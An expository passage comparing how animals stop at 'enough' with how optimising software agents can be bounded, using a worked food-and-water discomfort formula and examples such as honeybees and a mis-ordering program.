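An animal also has other needs to attend to. Suppose its ideal level of both food and water is 10 units, and its discomfort is

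discomfort = (10 − food)² + (10 − water)²

If the animal has 6 units of food and 4 of water, another unit of food would reduce its discomfort by 7 and another unit of water would reduce it by 11, so it does better to drink. After it drinks two units, the two needs are equal. Once its food reaches 10, eating another unit would increase its discomfort by 1. An agent with food as its only goal could also stop eating at 10, but it would then have nothing better to do than make more certain of its food. An animal that also needs water would go thirsty while doing this.

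An agent that minimised this formula would still be an optimiser, though one with a limited goal. The formula also sets an exchange rate between food and water, and Simon doubted that organisms have one.

An animal that keeps looking for food after it has enough uses time and energy and may expose itself to predators, and extra fat makes a small bird slower to escape. A software agent's extra work uses electricity and money, but these affect what it does only if somebody includes them in its score or gives it a budget.

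A programmer can make an artificial agent stop at good enough by setting an upper limit, adding other goals and penalizing effort, but the numbers are hard to get right. Natural selection has adjusted animals' needs over many generations, and their bodies enforce some limits whatever they do, such as how much a bird can eat. An ordering program without such limits can buy a thousand times too many boxes because of a misplaced decimal point.

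Animals, too, sometimes keep going after their needs are met. Satiation is most reliable where excess regularly harmed an animal's ancestors, and less reliable where they could store a surplus. A honeybee colony with room in its combs keeps collecting nectar long after its workers have eaten, and people can keep accumulating money all their lives.
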